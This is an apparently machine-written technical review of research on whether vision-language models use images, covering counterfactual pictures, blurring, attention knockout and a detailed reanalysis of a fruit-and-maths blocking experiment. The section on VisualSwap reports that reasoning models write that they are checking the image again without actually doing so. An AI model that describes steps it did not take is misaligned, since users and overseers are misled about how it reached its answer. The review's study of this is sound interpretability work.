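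For leg counts, by contrast, there is good evidence that the extra leg reaches the decoder. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the image tokens from a model's last layer to redraw the picture. They trained the redrawing system only on ordinary photographs, so it was unlikely to add a fifth leg unless the tokens encoded one. Two people counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and in 97.8% of those from Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. All three models scored close to zero when asked about the same kind of pictures. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so the information must have been present throughout the decoder.

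However, a model could fail to count the five legs even if every layer carries enough information for a system to redraw them. The model also forms its answer at the last position in the sequence, not at the image tokens.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) looked at that last position using 197 matched pairs from VLMBias. Each pair has an ordinary picture and an altered one, with the same question for both. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer for the altered picture.

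The researchers trained a small classifier at every layer to read the count from the vector at the last position of the prompt. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3B model gave the familiar number, and 62.5% for the 7B model, a reliable classifier at some middle layer had given the true count a probability above one half. The later layers then favoured the familiar number. This comes close to directly observing a detail that the model encoded but did not use. The evidence covers only about half of the failures, and the others may have had a different cause.

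Zhou and colleagues also tested what the vectors do. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on both pictures of a pair and copied the last position's vector from the altered run into the ordinary run, one layer at a time. For each copy they measured the change in

$$t = \text{score of the true count} - \text{score of the familiar count},$$

where the scores are the model's outputs before the softmax. Copying at the input of layer 27 raised t by 0.067 on average, and copying just after that layer's attention step raised it by 0.227. At the last layer the rise was 0.301. Since a copy there reproduces the altered run's output exactly, 0.301 is the whole average effect of the extra leg or stripe. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only about 1.35.

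Zhou and colleagues conclude that visual evidence has little influence until late in the decoder. However, later layers may be undoing the effect of an early copy, because it leaves the ordinary picture's image tokens in place for them to draw on again. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested models on pictures with unusual colours, such as a blue banana. Replacing only the last position's vector with one from a normal picture switched the answer to the familiar colour at most 1% of the time. Replacing the vectors at every position switched it in 60 to 84% of cases, and the image tokens accounted for most of the effect. The jump at layer 27 may therefore mark where the last position collects the information from the image tokens.

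### What attention and instructions add

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, studied the same problem by measuring attention. They used pictures in which people had marked the region that held the answer, such as a line on a receipt. In the deeper layers, models attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the picture, even when their answers were wrong. The researchers then darkened the parts that had received little attention and asked again. The share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points.

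This is weaker evidence than the redrawn legs. Attention shows where a model drew information from, but not what it obtained. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread a digit. The gain from darkening is ambiguous, because removing clutter may simply make the text easier to read. The largest gain, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is little evidence of where that model was attending, because a memory problem led Liu and colleagues to take the attention maps for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 from Qwen2.5-VL.

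A model can also disregard evidence it has already written down. In *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), models that had correctly listed the candidates in a picture still committed to a single one more than 95% of the time. A prompt that constrained how they used the visible evidence cut that rate to below 13%, but the same kind of prompt didn't help some models or made them worse.

Li and colleagues also compared pictures with sentences. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, pairs each of its 3,049 altered images with a sentence stating the same false fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower stands in a desert. They gave six models either the picture or the sentence, and told them to rely on it or to ignore it.

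| Correct answers | Evidence is a picture | Evidence is a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Told to rely on the evidence | 45.7% | 73.9% |
| Told to ignore the evidence | 68.9% | 69.5% |

The models could ignore a picture about as well as a sentence, but they were much worse at relying on a picture than on a sentence. Part of that gap must come from the difficulty of reading the picture, since the sentence states the answer outright. Models can also use an image when they shouldn't. One model was shown a watermelon with a red rind and told to ignore the image, but it still gave the colour as red.

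Whether a model relies on the picture or on prior knowledge depends on the subject of the question. In WhatIfVis, models without extra training on the task tended to use prior knowledge for questions about counts, weights and places, but the picture for those about colours and sizes. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) reports something similar for LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Janus-Pro. When a picture contradicts common knowledge, these models favour the familiar answer in their early layers but the picture's answer by the last layer. The poor results on leg counts therefore aren't representative of visual questions in general.

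### When an unchanged answer is reasonable

Many studies damage the picture instead of altering its content, and they treat an unchanged answer as a sign of neglect. This inference is riskier than with an altered picture, because the right answer may not have changed. In *Seeing without Looking*, deleting three quarters of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3% on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. With no image at all, the accuracy of every model in the study fell to between 50 and 57%. The models therefore needed the picture, although a quarter of its tokens was nearly enough. The visual encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens still describe parts of the picture whose own tokens were deleted.

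The same study then removed only the object in question. Before the removal, the seven models answered yes 93 to 99% of the time on POPE pictures that contained the object.

| Change to the picture | Models still answering yes |
|---|---|
| Black fill over the object's exact shape | 67–94% |
| Black box over the object and its surroundings | 44–84% |
| An unrelated object in its place (six models) | 27–63% |

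When an object is blacked out, the shape and position of the patch can still be fairly good evidence of what was there, as with a glove-shaped patch at the end of a baseball player's arm. Replacing the object is the cleanest of these tests because the right answer is then definitely no. Qwen3-VL-4B had the lowest error rate and LLaVA-1.5-7B the highest.

Even when a model's answer stays the same, its probability can change. *Seeing without Looking* measures the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". This margin shrank after every one of these changes, but often not enough to turn a yes into a no. In those cases, the model used the object as evidence but gave more weight to the scene around it.

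Zhou and colleagues tried to rule out coincidence by blurring the pictures in seven steps, until even outlines disappeared, and counting an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. Across twelve benchmarks, 28.7% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B were unchanged, as were 32.2% from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 48.1% from LLaVA-NeXT-7B. If a model guessed afresh at each step, a yes/no answer would stay the same through all seven only once in 128 times.

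But a model may default to "no" when it can't make anything out, rather than guess afresh. If it also reads clear pictures well, all its original "no" answers would stay the same after blurring, and most of them would be right. The results on RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, look much like this. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence remains.

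Some answers that stay the same when the image is blurred clearly come from learned associations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "hay" at every level of blur when asked what some cows were eating, but the correct answer was grains. Its explanation shifted from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region that each question was about. Across six models and three benchmarks, this left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged on 40 to 97% of questions. When Zhang blurred the whole picture for Qwen3-VL-8B, they were almost unchanged on 6%. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 (0.51 for pairs from the same family and 0.37 for other pairs). Zhang attributes the overlap to a shared style of pretraining. It could equally mean that some questions are easy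 to answer from the rest of the picture, or that some blurred objects are still recognizable.

### Questions that the text can answer

Other benchmark questions barely need the picture. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* describes tests of eight models on nine benchmarks, with a short caption in place of each picture. In about a third of the model-benchmark combinations, the model did as well or better with the caption. A brief description was enough in those cases, but it still carried information about the picture, so the result doesn't show that the models could have done without any visual information.

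*Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tests how well models estimate real-world measurements from a single photograph. For comparison, ChatGPT 5.5 made its estimates from text alone, using what is typical for each kind of object. Large vision-language models that received the photographs beat it on one of two test sets but not on the other. On a test set like the second, a model can ignore the image and still score as well, so its score doesn't show whether it used the image.

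Letting models answer "unknown" doesn't help much. *Seeing without Looking* added it as a third option to the yes/no questions, and most models hardly ever chose it. The two exceptions were Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, which chose it 78% and 81% of the time when noise made up three quarters of the picture. Neither chose it when there was no image.

That result helps explain the earlier finding that Qwen3-VL-32B declined to answer about black pictures but not about missing ones. Here the questions and permitted answers were the same in both conditions and only the image differed, which supports the explanation that this model needs a full set of image tokens before it reports that something is wrong.

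### Saying "let me check the image again"

Models that reason at length often write that they will look at the picture again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test called VisualSwap to find out whether the models do. A model first reasons about one picture. The researchers then add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replace the picture with a very similar one that has a different answer, and let the model continue. They made 800 pairs of pictures from existing mathematics and university-level questions.

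The table gives accuracy on a normal run and after the swap. "Thinking" versions have extra training to reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Ordinary version, normal → swapped | Thinking version, normal → swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 76.0% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 84.9% → 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 88.8% → 34.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% → 21.4% | 69.8% → 27.4% |
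| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 79.9% → 19.6% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 48.6% to 29.4%, and two thinking models that other developers built on it fell by 21.8 and 29.3 points. When the models received each picture on its own, their accuracy on the old and new sets differed by at most 6.3 points, so the new pictures were not much harder.

Shi and colleagues' claim that thinking versions are nearly three times as vulnerable holds only for the larger Qwen3-VL models. In Qwen3-VL-8B and the other families, the drop was less than twice as large for thinking versions as for ordinary ones. The paper also says that size doesn't help. In the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, the drop even grew with size, from 39.4 to 54.6 points, while the ordinary versions show no clear trend.

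The models could still use the new picture. When a user told Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking to check the image again, its accuracy recovered from 34.1% to 85.4%, with all of its earlier reasoning still in the prompt. The user's message also raised attention to the image much more than the model's own sentence did. The researchers then doubled the attention weights on the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which raised its accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8% and recovered nearly half of what it had lost. Because they changed the attention directly, this result shows that too little attention to the image caused part of the failure.

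VisualSwap shows that when a model says it is checking the image, that is poor evidence that it did. It doesn't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong, because an image doesn't normally change partway through an answer, so a model that relies on its earlier description will usually be right.

Silent neglect, like a mirage, is harder to notice than a denial, partly because a user who reads that a shoe has "three stripes" has to count them to find the error. Most shoes with that logo do have three, so answering from habit is usually correct and raises benchmark scores. The model's confidence doesn't reveal the error either. Zhang shows six questions that three models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence, and blurring the relevant region had almost no effect on their predictions.

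### Comparing Qwen and LLaVA

Three of these studies tested Qwen and LLaVA models of similar size under the same protocol.

| Result | Qwen | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Altered colour: picture's answer beats the familiar one (Nooralahzadeh and colleagues) | Qwen2-VL-7B: 75% | LLaVA-OneVision: 96%; LLaVA-NeXT: 82% |
| Altered size: picture's answer beats the familiar one (same study) | Qwen2-VL-7B: 85% | LLaVA-OneVision: 92%; LLaVA-NeXT: 64% |
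| Object replaced: model still says it is there (*Seeing without Looking*) | Qwen3-VL-8B: 34% | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 63% |
| Answer stays the same at every level of blur (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 28.7% | LLaVA-NeXT-7B: 48.1% |

The older LLaVA models kept their answers more often than the Qwen models when another object replaced the one in question or when blur removed the detail. The order was reversed when a black fill covered the object, with Qwen3-VL-8B still answering yes 94% of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 87%. The newer LLaVA-OneVision followed altered colours more reliably than any other model of its size in the comparison. In both LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-7B, the internal vectors for the normal and altered pictures differed just as much whether or not the model's answer matched the picture, so weak encoding doesn't explain the difference. Size mattered as well, since Qwen2-VL-72B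 also reached 96%.

These colour results compare the scores of two candidate words, not full replies, and Qwen2-VL is the predecessor of the model in the fruit experiment. Even so, they make it unlikely that a general tendency to ignore pictures explains why LLaVA-OneVision guessed a fruit when the researchers blocked its attention to the photograph. With its attention intact, the model nearly always favoured the colour shown in the picture.

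## How attention blocking works and what it can show

Changing a picture shows whether an answer depends on it, but not at which word the model used the picture or how the information reached that word. Attention blocking can help answer both questions. The researcher leaves the picture in the prompt and blocks the paths that carry information out of it, one at a time.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced the method, which they called attention knockout, in the 2023 paper *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. To find out how a text-only model retrieves a fact, they blocked the last position's attention to chosen words in the sentence. The prediction forms at that last position. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to models that take images, blocking links between the image and the question as well as links into the last position.

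### The procedure

A researcher first makes four choices:

1. the source tokens, whose information the block withholds (in the fruit experiment, the image tokens);
2. the receiving tokens, which lose access to the source;
3. the layers in which the block applies;
4. the generation step, meaning the point in the answer at which it applies.

The researcher then runs the model on the same prompt with and without the block, and compares the answers.

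Models don't always keep to the requested format, so the fruit's name may not be the seventh word. Gupta and colleagues therefore wait until the model has written "is", then block attention at the next step in all layers at once. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, instead block seven neighbouring layers at a time and slide this window through the decoder to find where a route matters. They use only questions that the model normally answers correctly, and measure the relative change in the probability of its answer. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is a change of −75%.

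The two runs also need identical settings. Osaka and colleagues found that the same block lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points under one way of batching the computation and by 28 under another.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write the block as a second mask, here called B, which they add to the causal mask M:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M + B\right), \qquad B_{s,t} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } s \text{ is a receiving token and } t \text{ a source token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

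In the earlier three-token example, the sequence was an image token, "fruit" and "is". Removing the link from the image to "is" changes only the bottom left entry of the combined mask:

$$M + B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & -\infty \\ -\infty & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

As before, the weights in the bottom row become 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

Gupta and colleagues instead write the block as a zero in the finished weights. Without rescaling, that would leave 0.24 for "fruit" and 0.09 for "is", which add up to only a third of the usual total. Both versions block everything from the image, but they disturb the rest of the computation differently.

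### Lazy and total blocking

The mask is a grid with a row for each receiving token and a column for each source token, both in prompt order. LLaVA-OneVision's prompts start with the image, followed by the puzzle, the instruction, and the words "The fruit in the image is". The image columns therefore form a vertical strip near the left edge. Lazy blocking masks this strip only in the bottom row, where the model predicts the fruit's name. Total blocking masks it in the rows of all tokens that come after the image.

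Lazy blocking therefore leaves open the indirect route through the puzzle and instruction tokens. The table gives the image's share of the mixture at "is" in the three-token example, assuming both layers have the same weights and the same block.

| Links removed | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Image to "is" (lazy blocking) | 0% | 53% |
| Image to "fruit" | 67% | 73% |
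| Both (total blocking) | 0% | 0% |

Total blocking takes more work because decoders normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them at each step. The vectors stored for tokens after the image already contain image information, so the researcher has to recompute them.

In Qwen2.5-VL's prompts, the image comes after the puzzle and instruction, so the two kinds of blocking differ only in how they affect the end-of-image marker, a few formatting tokens and the opening words of the answer. *Back to the Question* (2026) uses a similar series of blocks for prompts with several images. The series starts with the answer position alone and extends to all the text after the last image.

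An experiment by Osaka and colleagues shows how much the stored vectors can matter. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B a computer-generated scene divided into four quadrants. They first asked which quadrant held, for example, the only red triangle, and supplied the correct reply. They then asked how many blue objects the same quadrant held, and the model reasoned step by step. Next, the researchers replayed the first 64 tokens of an answer in two conditions. In one, the second question's tokens could attend to the image, and in the other they could not. From token 65 onwards, the researchers also blocked the answer's attention to the image.

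| Origin of the 64 tokens | Accuracy lost if the question had access | Accuracy lost if it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Written with access | 6 points | 14 points |
| Written without access | 16 points | 36 points |

The opening text was identical within each row, so the difference must have started in the vectors behind that text. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than giving the same count every time. Of the 67 wrong answers, 43 stated that the quadrant held only the object from the first question. Those 43 answers are denials in the wider sense, and they came from a larger model in the same family as the one that denied the fruit.

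### Descriptions that came through the question

Kaduri and colleagues demonstrated the indirect route in 2024 with InternVL2-76B. They asked it to describe 80 photographs, with and without a block, and had a language model list the objects in each pair of descriptions. They scored the match with

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared}}{2 \times \text{shared} + \text{missing} + \text{added}}$$

If the original description names ten objects and the new one names eight, with four in common, then six are missing, four are added, and the score is 8/18 = 0.44. The practical ceiling was about 0.8 because it is often unclear whether two phrases name the same object.

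With all the generated tokens blocked from attending to the image, the model still scored 0.4. It named the main objects and even some of their positions, although this information could reach the answer only through the question's tokens. The question only asked for a description of the image, so its wording didn't reveal what the image showed. The question's tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received more than 60% of the generated tokens' attention.

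The researchers then reversed the block, so that the generated tokens could attend to the image but the question tokens couldn't, and the score fell to zero. Attention weights alone wouldn't have predicted this, because in the three-token example, blocking "fruit" from the image left more of the image at "is" than lazy blocking did.

Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the question tokens hold a compressed version of the picture and that the model needs it. The score of 0.4 is good evidence for the first claim. The score of zero is weaker evidence for the second, because the replies stopped making sense, which could also happen if the block left the question tokens in a state the rest of the model couldn't handle.

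### High attention without useful information

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes almost nothing. In *See What You Are Told* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues found sinks among the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same few image tokens drew heavy attention whether the model was processing "knife" or "cup". Their vectors had extreme values in the same two dimensions as the vector of the start-of-text token, a known sink in language models. They were in the background slightly more often than image tokens in general.

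Kang and colleagues then blocked attention from the text to these tokens, and performance hardly changed. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens, and performance fell substantially. The harm therefore depends on which tokens are blocked, not only on how many.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues found the same mismatch in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes video and sound. The last position's attention to the video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high through the final layer. Blocking that attention from layer 31 onwards did not change accuracy on four-option questions, which stayed at 42.24%. Blocking all the text's attention to both video and sound in those layers gave 42.52%.

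These results make it risky to infer from an attention map that a model used the image. They are less of a problem for blocking, which the researchers used to discover that the attention was not affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues also used blocking to check for attention sinks. The first token of the prompt drew about 30% of the attention in some of their models, but blocking it throughout the answer did not make the answers worse.

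### States the model never met in training

In ordinary training, every token after an image can attend to it. When that attention is blocked, the decoder still has image tokens in its input but receives nothing from them, which never happens with a normal prompt. Its answer may therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves on real inputs.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied this problem for methods that edit a model's internal vectors. They illustrate it with a disc of radius r that contains all the natural states of one kind. Combining the first coordinate of a state at the right edge, (r, 0), with the second coordinate of a state at the top, (0, r), gives the new state (r, r). Each coordinate is normal on its own, but the new state is √2·r ≈ 1.41r from the centre, which is outside the disc. They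 measured similar departures from natural states in three common editing methods.

A departure from the model's usual activations is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, since the model may then give the answer the researcher expected for an unrelated reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds such pathways to a real model with a small edit. Because researchers then know which interventions are misleading, they can use these cases to score methods for detecting the problem.

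Grant and colleagues did not test attention blocking, so their results don't show how far it pushes a model from its natural states. Osaka and colleagues list the unnatural mask on their question tokens as a limitation. This matters especially for denials, because "No image provided" might be how Qwen2.5-VL-7B normally responds when it lacks visual information, or it might be a by-product of the block. Sending the same fruit prompts without the image would be a partial check. If the model gave the same reply, the block would be less likely to have created the behaviour.

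### Damage or lost content

A block withholds information, but it also shifts attention weight to other tokens, and either change could spoil an answer. Shifting weight can be very destructive by itself. Kang and colleagues took 60% of the attention that sinks received in LLaVA-1.5-7B and spread it over the other image tokens. Scores rose slightly when they did this only in the heads, the parallel attention calculations within each layer, that focus on the image. When they did it in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on three benchmarks, even though it still had access to every token.

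One way to test whether a block causes general damage is to apply it at a step where the image shouldn't matter. Gupta and colleagues used total blocking while the models wrote "The fruit in the image is", then lifted it before the models named the fruit. The four models identified 65.5 to 70.9% of the fruits correctly, compared with about 65% without a block. Applying the same block while the models named the fruit reduced accuracy by 27 to 50 points.

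The slight gains in the control are probably not real improvements. In another test, the researchers blocked attention to the instruction after LLaVA-OneVision-7B had finished the sentence about the fruit, and its fruit accuracy still rose from 64.9% to 70.7%. The block came too late to change that sentence, so something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps how the automatic judge scored replies of different lengths. Gaps of five or six points in this experiment are therefore weak evidence that a block had any effect.

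Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing attention. They gave models a photograph and a caption that disagreed about where an object was, and asked for the object's position according to each. When they multiplied attention to the image or the caption just as LLaVA-OneVision-7B began to describe the position in that source, its rate of fully correct answers rose from 21.3% to 49.8%. When they raised attention to the image throughout the answer, the rate fell to 8.6%. General disruption can explain the drop but not the rise, which suggests that the timing of attention matters for these models.

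Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, designed stricter controls, although they blocked selected heads instead of selected tokens. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B which of four things a photograph showed, blocked 100 heads from attending to the image, and measured how far the probability of the right option fell. They then subtracted the fall for a photograph that showed none of the four, to cancel out general effects.

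The result was about 0.12 for the two most important sets of heads and close to zero for 250 random sets drawn from the same layers. It was at most 0.025 for sets chosen to cause as much general damage as possible, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads. Cutting those same sets off from the text, however, lowered the probability of the right answer to a text-only question by 0.23 to 0.78.

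Kadir and Sonntag's results show that a block can remove visual content without causing general damage to the model. Not every block necessarily does this, and general damage could still explain the zero that Kaduri and colleagues reported.

### Swapping the stored image

Osaka and colleagues used a more direct test, changing the image while leaving the model's access to it intact. They returned to the four-quadrant scenes and compared two moments in the model's reasoning, one just before it wrote a colour it needed for the count and one after it had written enough to determine the answer.

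Blocking the image at the first moment lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, but blocking it at the second did not lower it. When the question tokens also lacked access to the image, accuracy fell by 29.0 points at the first moment and 1.4 points at the second. However, the loss at the first moment could still come from disruption.

To test this, the researchers made a second version of each scene, with objects recoloured to change the correct count. They ran the model on this version and saved the keys and values of its image tokens at every layer. Partway through the model's answer about the original scene, they replaced the original image keys and values with the saved ones. The text and its stored keys and values still came from the original scene.

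Swaps at the first moment moved answers towards the count in the second scene, but swaps at the second moment did not. The researchers could predict which wrong answer would become more common, whereas general disruption should lead to wrong answers of all kinds.

Two further checks support this reading. Replacing the stored image with an identical copy reproduced the original continuation token for token in all 59 cases checked. Recolouring an object in a different quadrant, which left the correct count unchanged, reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

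The swap also creates an unnatural combination of text vectors from one scene and image vectors from another. The second moment comes after the colours but also later in the answer, so the model's count may already be fixed for some other reason. The result is established only for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on artificial scenes.

A researcher could run a similar test in the fruit experiment by replacing the stored photograph of an apple with one of a banana at the step where the model should name the fruit. If the model wrote "banana", it would be taking the name from the image tokens at that step. This would confirm what the block removes, but it would not explain why one model then denies the image and another guesses.

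### What blocking can't reveal about training

When the controls hold, blocking can show that a particular model needs a particular route at a particular step, and what the model writes without it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that blocking measures how much worse a model does without a route, not whether the model uses that route in normal operation, so the paper also uses tests that insert information from a different input.

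None of these tests can show how the model came to behave as it does, because blocking changes a trained model's computation for one answer without changing its training. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B had learned to deny from examples of unanswerable questions, it would produce "not applicable" under the block. But it might produce the same words if it had never seen such examples and had learned from ordinary text that "not applicable" is a common way to fill in a form.

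Comparing two model families under the same block doesn't show why they differ. Gupta and colleagues note that their models differ in the underlying language model, the order of the input, the training data and the training method, and say that the cause of the denials is difficult to isolate. To attribute the difference to training, researchers would need to train one architecture in two ways, keep the prompt the same, and apply the same block to both models.

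## The fruit-and-maths experiment on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision

Gupta and colleagues wanted to follow a model's attention while it wrote an answer that drew on two unrelated sources. They took 938 photographs of 11 kinds of fruit from OpenImages, a public collection of labelled pictures, and paired each at random with a problem from GSM-8K, a set of school maths word problems. A problem about penguins or crayons gives no clue to the fruit, so the model can identify it only from the photograph.

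The researchers instructed each model to name the fruit first and then give the solution, using two fixed sentences: "The fruit in the image is [fruit_name]" and "The answer to the math puzzle is [numeric_answer]". Because the wording was fixed, they knew at which step a model should need the image. They tested LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (0.5B and 7B) and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion. Each reply stopped after 25 tokens. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the replies, and the researchers spot-checked the grades.

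Even without blocking, the four models named only about 65% of the fruits correctly. The labels may explain part of the shortfall. Some of the unblocked replies that Gupta and colleagues print name oranges, plums or blueberries, which are not among the 11 labels, so a model could describe a photograph accurately and still be marked wrong. The two models for which the researchers give maths scores did much worse on that task, with under 4% correct, probably because the format left no room for working.

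### Attention peaks at the fruit's name

At each step t, the researchers added up the attention that the token being generated gave to a group of tokens c, such as the image or the puzzle. They then averaged over the model's L layers and its H attention heads per layer:

$$\alpha_t(c) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j \in c} A_t[l,h,t,j]$$

The shares of all the groups add up to 1. Some tokens get a large share at almost every step, so the researchers subtracted each group's average over all steps and all prompts, which left only the rises and falls around that average. Gemini also labelled each word of a reply by its role, for example as part of the fruit's name, so that the researchers could average over replies with different wording.

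In all four models, the image's share was higher at the fruit's name than at the words leading up to it. The difference was 6.3 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, 6.1 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 4.8 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 3.0 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The puzzle's share rose similarly at the maths answer. When the researchers asked for the maths first, the two peaks swapped places, so they depend on the task rather than the position in the reply.

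The pattern may have emerged before the models were trained on images. Qwen2-7B, the text-only language model inside LLaVA-OneVision-7B, shifted its attention similarly when it had to solve a maths puzzle and then name the sport in a short news item.

### Accuracy with the image blocked

The researchers then blocked attention to the image at two points, the fruit's name and the words before it.

| Fruits named correctly | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
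|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Lazy blocking at the name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| Total blocking at the name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| Total blocking at the words before the name | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

Blocking attention to the image while the model writes "The fruit in the image is" does no harm because the instruction specifies those words, so the model can copy them without any information about the photograph. The block ends before the model has to name the fruit, so it can attend to the image tokens directly at that step.

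In Qwen2.5-VL's prompts, lazy and total blocking differ only in how they treat the few tokens between the image and the fruit's name. About half of these tokens are formatting markers, and the rest are the opening words. Total blocking lowered the 7B model's score by 18 points more than lazy blocking did, so these tokens must have held information about the fruit that the model could use when it had no direct access to the image. In the 3B model, the two kinds of blocking had almost the same effect.

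LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B is the exception, because lazy blocking did much more damage than total blocking despite withholding less information. Gupta and colleagues report that lazy blocking produced more leakage and more denials in this model. They give no rates, but the result means denial isn't wholly absent from the LLaVA-OneVision family.

### Four kinds of reply

Gupta and colleagues sorted the replies under blocking into four types.

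In some replies, the model follows the language prior and names a common fruit whatever the photograph shows. LLaVA-OneVision-7B did this most often, usually answering "banana".

In other cases, the model answers with a word from the puzzle. Given a puzzle about a man with cats, dogs and rabbits, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B wrote that the fruit in the image was "cats". Other puzzles led it to answer "chairs", "shovel" and "exit C".

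Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced most of the denials. It wrote that the fruit was "not applicable" because there was no image, or that it was "not relevant to the math puzzle".

The fourth type is recovery, in which a Qwen2.5-VL model starts with a denial but then names the fruit. In one case, the 3B model answered that the fruit is "not oranges; it is a close-up of oranges".

The paper includes a grid for each model, with the true fruit in the rows and the reply in the columns. The counts below are sums of the cells in those grids, and the researchers state only a few of the rates themselves. Each grid adds up to 927 replies instead of 938, one fewer for every kind of fruit, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

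| Reply | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fruit | 285 (31%) | 139 (15%) | 513 (55%) | 356 (38%) |
| Wrong fruit | 106 (11%) | 654 (71%) | 202 (22%) | 85 (9%) |
| Denial | 5 (under 1%) | 5 (under 1%) | 130 (14%) | 410 (44%) |
| Word from the puzzle | 431 (46%) | 94 (10%) | 25 (3%) | 49 (5%) |
| Other | 100 (11%) | 35 (4%) | 57 (6%) | 27 (3%) |

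The difference between the two 7B models, 410 denials against 5, is far too large to be due to chance. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered "banana" 579 times, or in 62% of its replies, although bananas appear in only 8% of the photographs. It called 104 of the 179 strawberries bananas. "Apple" made up another 16% of its replies.

Results also varied with model size within each family. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model denied the image three times as often as the smaller one. In LLaVA-OneVision, the smaller model mostly borrowed words from the puzzle, while the larger one mostly guessed a fruit. Gupta and colleagues report leakage in 50 to 60% of the smaller model's replies, but the grid shows 46%. The higher figure would fit if it included replies marked "other", which bring the total to 57%.

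### More correct answers than guessing allows

Gupta and colleagues ask why accuracy doesn't fall to zero under total blocking, and they answer that popular guesses are sometimes right and that Qwen models recover. The grids allow a check on the first part. If a model's replies had nothing to do with the photographs, the expected number of correct answers would be

$$E = \sum_{f} \frac{n_f \, r_f}{N}$$

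where n_f is the number of photographs of fruit f, r_f is the number of times the model replied with f, and N is 927. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B this gives about 78, against 139 in the grid. For the 0.5B model it gives about 51, against 285. That model answered "strawberry" 69 times, and all 69 photographs showed strawberries. No language prior could do that, so information from the image must have reached many of these answers in spite of the block.

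The researchers block the image at the step after the word "is", but the model could have named the fruit outside that step. If it writes "a" or "an" there, the fruit's name comes one step later, when the image is available again. One of the unblocked replies from Qwen2.5-VL-7B begins "The fruit in the image is an apple". A reply that gives only the fruit's name would contain no "is" to trigger the block. Gupta and colleagues note that models often depart from the format, and that LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B shortens the opening to "The fruit is". They don't say how often the fruit's name fell outside the blocked step.

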